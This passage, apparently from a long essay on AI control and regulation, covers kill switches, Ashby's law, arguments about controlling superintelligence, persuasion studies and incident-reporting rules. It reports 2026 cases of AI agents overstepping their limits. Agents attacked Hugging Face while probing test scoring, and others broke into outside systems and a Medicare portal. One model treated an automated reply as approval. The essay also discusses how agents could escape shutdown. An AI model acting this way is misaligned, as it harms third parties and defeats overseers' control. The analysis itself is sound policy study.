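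The bill would settle who is entitled to shut down an AI model, which is often unclear. In a statement published by the Office of Ted Lieu, one supporter argues that no law now guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful models when the models malfunction or slip out of human control. According to Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*, the bill covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a sufficiently large model, and defying an emergency shutdown order could cost them up to $20 million a day. That maximum is nearly 15 times the model's daily revenue for a company just above the threshold, but only about 15 per cent of daily revenue for one that earns $50 billion a year, so the fine alone might not persuade the larger company to obey quickly.

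The trigger may be the weaker part of the bill. According to Tom's Hardware, an order is possible when a deployed model causes catastrophic harm. The bill was prompted by a test in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but the damage was well short of a catastrophe, so an order might not have been available. The duty to maintain a working switch could still have helped, because the company itself would be free to use it earlier.

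An order would also affect people who had done nothing wrong. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the problem of continuity for businesses that depend on a model. California's legislature faced the same difficulty in 2024 when it passed SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely, and to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

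A more basic objection is that a distributed system has no single switch. When an agent uses a model on its developer's own servers, the developer can cut it off, but the agent's software may be able to continue with another company's model. An agent can also start other agents. Suppose it starts 10 helpers and each of these starts 10 more, so that 111 are running. If a stop command reaches each one with a probability of 99 per cent, the chance that all of them stop is

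*0.99¹¹¹ ≈ 0.33*

or about one in three. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want operators to keep track of every task that an agent hands on to another.

Another way to stop agents does not require a complete list of them. Each agent receives a password that expires after, say, five minutes, and must get a new one from a central server to keep working. To stop all the agents, the operator stops issuing passwords. Every agent then loses access within five minutes, even those nobody knew about, much as a spring-loaded valve on a tank closes when the power fails. However, a fault in the central server would also stop every agent, including any that handle payments.

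No developer can do this with a model that people have downloaded and run on their own computers, because the developer cannot recall the copies. Stopping a copy requires finding the computer it runs on, or asking the banks, websites and cloud companies it uses to block its accounts. Breeden cites estimates that openly available models may be only four to eight months behind the most advanced closed ones.

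## What rising capability does to control

A stop command helps only if somebody gives it in time. In May 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned in the journal *Science* that people might be too slow. A driver may hit a wall before he can react, and a fast machine may finish something irreversible before its owners know enough to interfere. Wiener concluded that people should make sure beforehand that the purpose they give a machine is the one they really want. He also believed that machines could exceed some of their designers' limits, citing among other examples a program that had learned to play draughts well enough to beat the man who wrote it.

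Arthur Samuel of IBM published a refutation in the same journal in September. He argued that a machine has no will, and that any intentions it seems to have are its programmer's, or subsidiary ones derived by following the programmer's rules. His program had improved at draughts because he had told it how to improve.

Samuel's reply does not deal with speed. Knight Capital's software had no will either, yet it did enormous damage before anyone stopped it. His argument about intentions is also weaker for a language model than for a draughts program. Samuel chose which features of a position his program could consider. A language model's developers choose its training data and methods, but they do not specify the subsidiary goals it may later adopt. An agent that has to score well on a test might adopt the goal of finding out how the scoring works. On Samuel's account, that goal still comes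 from the people who set the test, but this offers little reassurance if they did not foresee it.

### Requisite variety

Ashby's law of requisite variety turns a worry like Wiener's into a theorem about numbers. Suppose that without heating, a greenhouse would be 0 to 7 whole degrees too cold on any given night, which gives eight possible cases. The heater is either off or adds 4 degrees.

| Effect of the weather | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 | −4 | −5 | −6 | −7 |
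|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result with heater off | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 | −4 | −5 | −6 | −7 |
| Result with heater on | +4 | +3 | +2 | +1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 |

The gardener does best by leaving the heater off on the four mildest kinds of night and turning it on for the four coldest. The greenhouse then ends up 0, 1, 2 or 3 degrees too cold, which is four possible outcomes. No other way of using this heater can reduce the number further. With the heater on the same setting, two different kinds of night never end at the same temperature. Each temperature can therefore occur on at most two kinds of night, once with the heater off and once with it on, so eight kinds of night must produce at least four temperatures. In general,

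*outcomes ≥ disturbances / responses*

A heater with eight settings, from 0 to 7 degrees, could hold the greenhouse at a single temperature.

The law assumes that every disturbance needs its own response, but many good controls avoid that need. If a bank declines every payment above $5,000, it has one response for all of them, however many ways an agent finds to ask. People sometimes apply the law to AI by treating an agent as the source of disturbances, and conclude that as agents become able to do more things, their overseers will eventually have too few responses. That conclusion doesn't follow where one response covers many actions. The law also counts possibilities rather than measuring cleverness. A program that sent random orders to a broker would have enormous variety, yet ordinary pre-trade checks would contain it.

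Ashby's law is more troubling when overseers must let most actions through and judge each on its merits. A reviewer who can only approve or refuse an email can't change its recipient, correct it or delay it, though it may need one of these. An overseer who can act only once an hour may also have too little variety in their responses, even with powerful tools. If rising capability adds new kinds of harm that no existing response covers, overseers will need more responses, but the law does not imply that they will be unable to find them.

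### A chief executive at one-fiftieth speed

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce the risks of AI, believes that overseers will fall behind for good. He makes the case in *Control Inversion*, which the Future of Life Institute published in November 2025. It concerns superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. For Aguirre, meaningful human control of such a system requires five properties:

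- people can comprehend the system;
- they can change its goals;
- they can set boundaries on its behaviour;
- they can override its decisions;
- they can shut it down in an emergency.

The tank controller has all five properties: an engineer can read its formula, an operator can change its set point, the float switch sets a boundary, a worker can move the valve by hand, and anyone can cut the power. A present-day agent largely lacks the first, and whether it has the others depends on the barriers around it. Aguirre offers three arguments that a superintelligence would lack these properties.

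His first argument is that control puts people in conflict with something faster and more strategic than they are, and he expects them to lose whatever restrictions they start with. Wan and colleagues' theorem about safety gates is a partial answer, because it holds even for a hostile controller, as long as the controller can't bypass the gate. That is hard to ensure for a system that writes software and talks to people.

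The next argument assumes that the system means well. It uses the analogy of a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth of the company's rate. While the executive spends an hour on one report, 50 hours pass for everyone else, so the situation has changed before the executive finishes reading. In *Import AI 435*, Jack Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, writes that the staff would find well-meaning ways to route decisions around their boss, and real authority would pass to the company without a rebellion. Clark found the analogy quite persuasive.

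Some real overseers are about this slow. A non-executive director might give a company 40 hours a year while each employee works 2,000, which is also a ratio of 1 to 50. Boards still exercise some control, through budgets, auditors and the power to dismiss managers. A broker's limits work similarly, since people set them slowly and software applies them instantly. Aguirre's analogy is therefore a stronger argument against approving individual decisions than against setting limits in advance. But boards rely on auditors who work at the company's speed and understand its business, and boards have still missed large frauds. To oversee a superintelligence this way, people would need auditors that could keep up with it and that they had reason to trust.

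The last argument is about the conditions in which companies build AI. Competition pushes companies to move fast, customers want to delegate, and systems may spread beyond their developers' control. This argument does not depend on superintelligence. Many experienced users of Claude Code already let it act without approval. If Aguirre is right, people will often leave the available controls unused, and better controls will not solve that.

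Aguirre thinks there might be a route to controlled superintelligence through formally verified systems whose capability engineers expand gradually, but that taking it would require an almost complete reversal of current priorities. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, goes further and argues that advanced AI cannot be fully controlled. He treats measures that restrict what a system can do as temporary at best. He also makes the reasonable complaint that nobody has met the burden of proof by showing that highly capable machines can be controlled.

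Yampolskiy bases his conclusion on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He also demands complete safety, because he thinks partial safety is no use against a risk of extinction. No refinery meets that standard, and even the highest safety integrity level allows some failures. A proof that control cannot be perfect would not establish how likely control is to fail, or whether a particular barrier would hold against a particular system.

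### People with AI tools

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor object to comparing advanced AI with unaided people. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who are using AI. A company whose agents act too fast for its staff to check could use other software to check them, and in Ashby's terms each such tool adds to the responses the staff can make.

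Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that chess is an exception, because a person working with a chess program can hardly do better than accept its moves. They think few important tasks are like this.

A person with an AI tool is, almost by definition, at least as good as the tool alone, because the person can copy its answers. But a person who can only copy is not in control. If an accounts manager asks one model whether another model's payments are honest and cannot check the reply, the manager has delegated the judgement to the first model. Narayanan and Kapoor's reply works if people can check the tool's reports, or if the tool has a long record of being right. It works less well if the tool is another copy of the model being examined, because the copy may make the same mistakes.

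### Two predictions about human limits

In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor made two predictions that can now be compared with test results. They wrote that AI would not be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans", particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people "to act against their own self-interest". They reasoned that chance accounts for much of the error in such tasks and that trained people are already near the limit of what anyone can achieve.

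*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest relevant test of persuasion. The test included 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. In three of the four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The human persuaders included 56 leading competitive debaters, who chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win bonuses of up to £1,000.

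| Persuader | Average change in agreement, in points, compared with a neutral chat |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Leading debaters | 8.3 |
| Leading debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and length | about 10 |
| AI without those limits | about 13 |

No individual debater or member of the public scored above the AI's average. Coaching let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations, but it produced no statistically clear improvement.

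The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers made it write messages of about 55 words and take about 92 seconds over each. Without the limits, it replied almost at once with nearly 300 words, and it made about 37 factual claims per conversation, compared with 12 under the limits. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

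In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and canvassers from a firm that had worked for the charity raised it by about 7 pence.

This does not refute the prediction as Narayanan and Kapoor worded it. People lose nothing by changing their minds about a policy, and a pound is a very small loss. Narayanan and Kapoor had dismissed an earlier test in which people gave up a £20 bonus, partly because people often give to charity anyway. The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect on donations.

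The results do undermine the reasoning behind the prediction. If trained people were near the limit of persuasion, the AI should not have beaten world-champion debaters by several points. Its advantage came from speed and volume, which Narayanan and Kapoor had considered irrelevant to most tasks. But the debaters had no AI help during the conversations, so the experiment did not test whether people working with AI could match the AI.

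Persuasion matters for control because an agent may have to persuade the person who approves its actions, a danger Hackenburg and colleagues mention. The effect of persuasion fades within months, but that hardly matters when approving a payment takes seconds. Their experiment suggests that a company could limit an agent's requests to 50 words and a few checkable facts, so that it cannot overwhelm the reviewer with claims. The agent might still be as persuasive as a coached debater, so the reviewer would also need an independent source of information.

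In contest results published by the first half of 2026, models had come closer to the best human forecasters but had not overtaken them. The Forecasting Research Institute, which asks people and language models the same questions about future events, found that the best models beat the median member of the public but were still about 20 per cent behind superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. On a straight-line projection, the models would catch up in mid-2027. A program from the British company Mantic came eighth among several hundred entrants in a summer 2025 tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus.

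Those results don't refute the forecasting prediction. Nor would models matching the best human forecasters, because Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same unavoidable uncertainty to limit both people and machines. The informative results will come after models catch up. If their accuracy levels off near that of the best human teams, Narayanan and Kapoor will have been right about the limit, but if it keeps improving, the limit applied only to people.

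### What agents did in 2026

Evidence about agents and barriers became much more direct in the summer of 2026. The agents that attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July were taking part in an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and published its findings in August. OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents isolated from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the test was scored.

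That motive fits Samuel's account quite well, because the attack served a purpose that people had set and the agents needed no desire for power. It fits Wiener's warning even better, because a high score was a poor substitute for what OpenAI wanted, and the people in charge did not intervene in time. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company realised on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

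Later in July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during its security tests. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), a configuration error had left a third party's test environment connected to the internet. Anadolu Agency reported that the incidents dated back to April and that harmful software from one of the models had run on 15 systems.

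Barriers failed in these incidents, but we cannot tell from them whether the same barriers would have held weaker models. Two studies by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research organisation, make that comparison. In the first, a simulation that put no real systems at risk, AISI gave models a security test and watched whether they attacked software outside the test's scope. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 in none.

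Even the lower rate would be far too high for a company with many agents. If runs are independent, the chance of at least one completed attack in ten runs is

*1 − (1 − 0.063)¹⁰ ≈ 0.48*

for GPT-5.6 Sol, and about 97 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. When AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only listed parts of the environment were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated outside targets.

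Astra often asked for permission first, which neither of the older models did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A human reviewer would have had a chance to refuse. To benefit from this habit, a company has to block the action until a person answers and treat an ambiguous answer as a refusal.

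AISI had turned off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block such activity, so the percentages do not estimate how often it would occur in ordinary use. The model may also have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. Completing an attack requires both an attempt and the skill to finish it, but AISI found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned activity more often, so the increase does not come from skill alone.

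OpenAI had similar trouble with the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. In September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October release after it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI found the problem before release and acted on it, as Narayanan and Kapoor would hope.

AISI's second study told the models to break in, so it measured only their ability to do so. AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with strong security controls and no planted weakness. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports the results, which AISI published in December. GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target system in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

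| Case | Was the model supposed to attack the target? | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack | No | No comparison | About 700 of 1,200 agents took part |
| Anthropic's tests | No | No comparison | Access to three organisations |
| AISI's out-of-scope simulation | No | 6.3 per cent of runs | 29.2 per cent of runs |
| AISI's Zero Energy network | Yes | No successes | 23 successes in 23 completed runs |

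Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* attributes 12 of the 23 runs to GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 to GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 attempts imply, with 95 per cent confidence, a success rate of at least 78 per cent in that network. A typical successful run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, so an attacker with access to such a model could afford many attempts.

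### Poor barriers or stronger agents

Supporters of the control argument can reply that the barriers were simply bad. Kapoor and Narayanan thought known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's breaches happened after someone left a test environment connected to the internet. Even in Zero Energy, a configuration error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended.

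Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advised AISI on the network, gave some support to this interpretation. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, recommends removing unnecessary internet access, fixing weaknesses within hours and keeping tested backups. He acknowledges that none of this is new and thinks the necessary tools and standards already exist, but he believes applying them has become more urgent.

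The other interpretation is that the barriers were good enough for weaker systems but not for more capable ones. The clearest evidence is Zero Energy, where two models always got through a network that always stopped an older one. If the configuration error gave GPT-5.6 Sol the same head start, the error cannot explain the difference. The strong version of the control argument, that capability stops mattering, rules out such a case.

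The test had important gaps, however. AISI disabled the models' safeguards and some of Windows' built-in protections, and the systems lacked the latest security updates. The network was small and had no real users. It had automatic protection but no security team, and Haigh warned that the results do not show that a model could evade a capable security team. The typical successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours, compared with 42.6 hours for the older Astra. That is still long enough for people to notice and respond, but if the trend continues, security teams will have less time to do so, much as Wiener feared.

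The two interpretations are compatible, since a barrier is good or bad partly in relation to what it has to stop. The missing padlock at Buncefield was a fault whatever controller ran the tank. An obscure weakness in a network may do no harm for years, until a system arrives that can find it. Suppose a company accidentally leaves five gaps in its barriers each year, and a weak agent finds and uses one gap in 100. The company can expect a breach about once in 20 years. If a stronger agent uses every second gap, it can expect

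*5 × 0.5 = 2.5 breaches a year*

To get back to one breach in 20 years, the company would have to cut its mistakes to one gap in ten years, a fiftieth of the earlier rate. It may be fair to blame the company's carelessness for each breach, but the same carelessness used to do almost no harm.

The evidence counts heavily against the strong reading where the barriers are software that the agent can act on. It does not count against that reading for barriers such as a bank's payment limit or a spring-loaded valve, unless the agent finds another route to the money or the tank. The weak reading gains support, because control becomes more valuable when mistakes do more harm. But control also becomes harder to achieve, and AISI warned that isolation and monitoring could become less reliable as models get better at escaping and harder to oversee.

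### Capability on the side of control

The same abilities can strengthen the barriers. A company could use a model like GPT-6.2 Astra to attack a copy of its own network, then fix the weaknesses the model finds. Each attempt would cost a few hundred dollars, so the company could repeat the test after every major change. Many companies now test their security once a year at most.

Whether this favours the defender depends on who has the better model and who uses it first. Suppose a network has 20 weaknesses, and the defender's model finds each with a probability of 90 per cent. An attacker's model then searches what remains, also finding each weakness with a probability of 90 per cent. If the two searches are independent, the chance that the attacker finds at least one is

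*1 − (1 − 0.1 × 0.9)²⁰ ≈ 0.85*

If the defender's model finds 99 per cent of the weaknesses, the chance falls to about 17 per cent. A defender therefore benefits greatly from a better model, or from several months with a new model before attackers get it. The searches may not be independent, since two copies of one model could overlook the same weaknesses. That would help the defender here, although shared blind spots are a disadvantage when one model monitors another.

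Narayanan and Kapoor list other ways AI can help people stay in control. A system can learn to recognise when it is uncertain and pass the decision to a person. Engineers can check AI-written code with formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program has a certain property. A more capable model could help write those proofs, and ordinary software could check them, so nobody would need to trust the model. Formal verification works only for properties that someone can state precisely.

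Progress in one model can improve both the agent and its overseer. Capability helps control most when checking is easier than acting, as with a proof, and when people improve the checks as quickly as the agents. A company that adopts the newest agent but keeps last year's monitor has a more capable agent to control and no better way to check it.

### Systems that predict without acting

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposes building capable AI that is not an agent. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues describe a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict events without pursuing goals in the world. One part would generate theories to explain the available evidence, and another would answer questions by weighting each theory by its probability.

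Such a system could act as a guardrail for an agent by estimating the probability that a proposed action would cause harm. Suppose an agent wants to delete a file. The evidence makes it 90 per cent likely that the company has another copy, in which case deletion is harmless, and 10 per cent likely that this is the only one. A system that considered only the more likely possibility would allow the deletion, but one that weighed both would estimate a 10 per cent chance of harm. Software could block any action whose estimated chance of harm exceeded, say, 0.1 per cent. The approach requires the predictor to be honest about its uncertainty. Bengio hopes to ensure this by training it to explain the evidence rather than to please users or achieve results.

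The guardrail would still be probabilistic, so an agent might get past it by trying repeatedly, as Wan and colleagues showed. There is also no firm line between predicting and acting. Simple software could ask the predictor which command would most probably get an invoice paid, run that command, and ask again about the next step. The combination would be an agent, although its most capable part only answered questions. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop the idea, but no one has yet shown that such a system can be as capable as leading agents and stay free of goals.

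Aguirre favours a broader alternative. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he argues that the danger comes from combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence. His "Tool AI" could be very capable as long as it did not have all three to a high degree. A superhuman program for predicting protein shapes would qualify because it is intelligent but narrow. So would a broadly knowledgeable assistant that acted only under close human direction, if its intelligence stayed below superhuman level.

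Bengio and Aguirre agree with the control argument that a very capable machine need not be dangerous. But they would limit what companies build, because they do not trust barriers around autonomous systems to keep up with rising capability. Companies have strong reasons to add autonomy anyway, since customers pay for agents that complete tasks. Aguirre therefore wants governments to cap the computing power that companies may use for AI, and to hold developers strictly liable for harm from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence.

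## Licensing, incident reports and liability

Governments that regulate refineries and stock exchanges hold a particular company responsible for what its machines do, and do not normally limit how capable those machines may be. The company may have to vouch for its controls, get permission before it starts operating, report accidents and pay for the damage. People who accept automation may be relying on these duties as much as on the equipment. Most of these duties do not yet have a close equivalent for AI agents.

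### Signing for the controls

A broker with access to an American exchange must review its pre-trade checks and other controls at least once a year and document the review. Its chief executive must also certify each year that the controls comply with the market access rule and that the review took place. The requirement appears in the SEC's *Rule 15c3-5 — Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access*, a guide for small firms. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* describes periodic testing of the controls as the basis for the certificate.

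In its certificate for 2012, Knight Capital stated only that it had "processes" to comply with the rule. According to a legal note on Mondaq, the SEC found this inadequate because the certificate had to state that the controls complied. The difference matters because a firm can have a process for reviewing its controls and still have no check on the orders leaving its router. Knight also lacked adequate procedures to guide employees through a serious technical failure, according to the note. Besides the $12 million penalty, the SEC required Knight to hire an independent consultant to review its controls.

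The SEC's penalty was about 2.6 per cent of Knight's trading loss. Knight also needed an emergency investment of $400 million within days to stay in business. Its controls failed even though the risk of such losses gave it a strong financial reason to control its software, regardless of any SEC penalty.

The European Union requires something similar under RTS 6. Each year, a firm that trades by algorithm must assess its own systems, controls and plans for keeping the business running. Its risk managers write a validation report, its internal auditors (if it has any) check it, and senior management approves it. The firm must also test whether its systems can handle twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months. In both places, the firm does most of the checking itself. Having to sign makes it harder for senior managers to claim later that they knew nothing about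 the controls, but it does not ensure that the controls work.

### Permission to run a dangerous site

In Great Britain, the operator of a large fuel depot has to convince an outside regulator before starting. Sites that can hold 25,000 tonnes or more of petrol fall into the upper tier of the Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015. The operator must send the Competent Authority a safety report before building the site and again before running it, and must wait for the authority's conclusions. The report has to identify the major accidents that could happen and show that the operator has taken the necessary measures to prevent them and limit their effects. The operator must review the report at least every five years. If the measures are seriously deficient, the authority must prohibit the site from operating.

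Buncefield was in the top tier of an earlier version of these rules and had to have a safety report, but this requirement did not prevent the fire. Such a report can describe an independent switch on a tank without showing that the switch's padlock is missing.

In 2009 the High Court held the oil company Total liable for the damage, with claims from people and businesses running to hundreds of millions of pounds. In a separate case in 2010, a court fined Total £3.6 million and the maker and the installer of the switch £1,000 each. Compensation therefore gave oil companies a much stronger reason to be careful than the fines did.

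Accident investigators work separately from the courts. The NTSB, which investigated the Tempe crash, can demand evidence but cannot fine anyone, and American law bars people from using its reports as evidence in claims for damages. This gives companies less reason to hide mistakes from investigators. Investigators also hear about failures that hurt nobody. An American airline, for example, must notify the NTSB immediately if an aircraft's flight controls malfunction, even if the pilots land safely.

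AI has no equivalent body. METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face, but as a private organisation it has no legal power to demand a company's records.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which a minister later tabled in parliament, to reconstruct what followed.

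The agent was researching medical spending in an internal test, without the usual safeguards of public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government agency. It then got the Medicare server to run instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of program files and settings and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports that the non-public material it saw included aggregate statistics and internal file names.

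| What happened | Date in Australia, 2026 | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| The agent entered the portal | 19 June (18 June in the United States) | |
| OpenAI documented the incident internally | By 12 August | At most 54 days |
| OpenAI emailed Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 10 September | At least 29 days |
| Services Australia's staff saw the email | 11 September | Almost 36 hours |
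| They confirmed the weakness and took the portal offline | 15 September | 4 days |
| The Prime Minister's office learned of the incident | 19 September | 4 days |
| OpenAI appeared before a parliamentary inquiry | 6 October | 17 days |

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at the hearing. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) quotes him as saying that it is better to inform "even with partial information". He said the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

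In regulated industries, the company does not get that choice. An Australian bank must notify its regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a serious information security breach. OpenAI took almost ten times as long. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, a financial firm must send a first notice within 24 hours of becoming aware of a major computer incident, and fuller reports later. The first notice can be incomplete, which deals with Kwon's reason for waiting.

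These rules bind the organisation that suffers the breach. The people who wrote them had little reason to expect that an intruder would be a company willing to report itself. Even a 72-hour rule for OpenAI would have solved only part of the problem. The 72 hours would have started when OpenAI became aware of the break-in. If that happened on 12 August, the notice would have been due on 15 August, 57 days after the agent entered the portal, compared with the actual 83. Most of the delay came from the time OpenAI took to find out what its agent had done.

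OpenAI found the incident only by searching old records after the Hugging Face attack. Information Age reports that by October the company was spending more than $500,000 a day on the search and had informed more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents. Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not sent its email. A duty to report incidents therefore needs to include a duty to monitor and keep logs, or a company could comply simply by not looking for incidents.

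The government was also slow. OpenAI had written to a mailbox for public tips, and officials at first rated the incident low-impact. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the way OpenAI notified the government was unacceptable, but an agency that gives the public an address for reporting weaknesses should expect to receive urgent messages there too. On 19 September, a minister's representative was still asking whether anyone had told Australia's AI Safety Institute.

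### What developers have to report

The EU's AI Act contains two duties to report serious incidents. Companies that supply high-risk AI systems must normally report an incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. This duty has little to apply to in practice until the postponed high-risk rules take effect. Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, must already report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". The Commission can fine these developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

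As Gardhouse and colleagues explain, a voluntary code of practice shows developers how they can meet their duties. It sets deadlines of two to 15 days for first reports, depending on the harm, with five days for serious cybersecurity breaches. A developer that follows the code would have to act much faster than OpenAI did in Australia.

But the Medicare break-in might not have counted as a serious incident under the Act, which defines one by its results, such as a death, serious damage to property, a breach of fundamental rights or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. The agent read some statistics and file names, which caused none of these in any obvious way. It was also an unreleased model in an internal test, and the Act mainly concerns models on the EU market. An airline has to report a failed flight control because the next failure may kill someone, but the Act's definition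 gives regulators much less information about near misses.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has a similar gap. Developers of the most advanced models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The Medicare break-in injured nobody and probably would not have met these definitions. Large developers must also publish how they manage catastrophic risks and follow what they publish, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

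Illinois will require audits from 2028. These could help with the 54 days, because an auditor can ask whether a company searches its agents' records before anything goes wrong.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Status | Main gap for a case like Medicare |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU duty for general-purpose models | Developers of the most capable models | Applies | Covers serious harm, and reaches unreleased models less clearly |
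| EU duty for high-risk systems | Suppliers, with some duties for users | Effectively postponed to 2027 and 2028 | Most agents are probably not high-risk |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | Applies | Covers injury and catastrophic risk |
| Illinois's audits | AI developers | From 2028 | An audit is not a notice to the victim |
| White House accord | Six companies that signed it | Voluntary | Nobody can enforce it in court |

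President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Brokers can already be fined for ignoring similar requirements, but a company that ignores the accord risks only embarrassment.

### Making it worthwhile to report

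A company that finds a hidden break-in has a reason to keep quiet. Let *R* be what reporting costs it in reputation, *q* the probability that others would discover the incident anyway, and *F* the extra penalty for concealment. If discovery would do the same damage to its reputation, reporting is the cheaper choice on average when

*R < q × (R + F)*

If reporting costs $10 million and others have a 5 per cent chance of discovering the incident, the concealment penalty *F* must exceed $190 million. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is far too low. If the company would also be fined $20 million for the break-in, whether it reported the incident or others discovered it, *F* would have to exceed $570 million. A company that feels morally obliged to report, or fears a much worse scandal later, may report anyway, as OpenAI eventually did.

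Lawmakers can encourage companies to report incidents by protecting those that do, as an Australian parliamentary committee has recommended. According to *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), a summary by the law firm Piper Alderman, regulators could not use the information in certain compulsory notices to impose penalties, but they could investigate independently and penalize companies for what they found. This would give regulators some of the NTSB's advantage without giving companies complete immunity. However, a company might escape punishment for carelessness that only its own notice revealed.

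### The company that uses the agent

The company that uses an agent is often not the one that built it. Under the market access rule, a broker is responsible for an agent's orders no matter who built the agent. Ordinary law can also hold the company using an agent responsible. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the chatbot on its website gave him wrong information about a discount. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

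The EU has also extended strict product liability to software, so an injured person does not have to prove negligence. The new rules cover products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. People can claim compensation for injuries, damage to private property and some data loss, but not for the loss of data used for professional purposes. If an AI agent deletes a company's database, the company will usually have to rely on its contract with the supplier or prove negligence.

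Proving negligence may be difficult because one company develops the model, another builds the agent, and a third gives the agent instructions and passwords. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents undermine the AI Act's assumptions that these roles are clearly divided and that risks stay fairly stable after release.

A vending machine experiment illustrates how an AI agent's risks can change with its setting. Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in its office, where it sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to anyone who pressed for them. A later trial there, with better models and a second agent acting as chief executive, went much better. The same system then moved to the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, where it lost over $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. A certificate from the developer would have been a poor guide to how the system behaved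 with new customers. A company that uses an agent needs to test it in its own setting, just as an operator has to assess the hazards of a particular site.

The AI Act will require companies to monitor the high-risk systems they use and to report serious incidents to the supplier and the authorities. Most companies that use an agent for invoices or travel bookings will have no such duty under the Act, although data-protection, payment and consumer law still apply to them.

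### Will the market reward good control?

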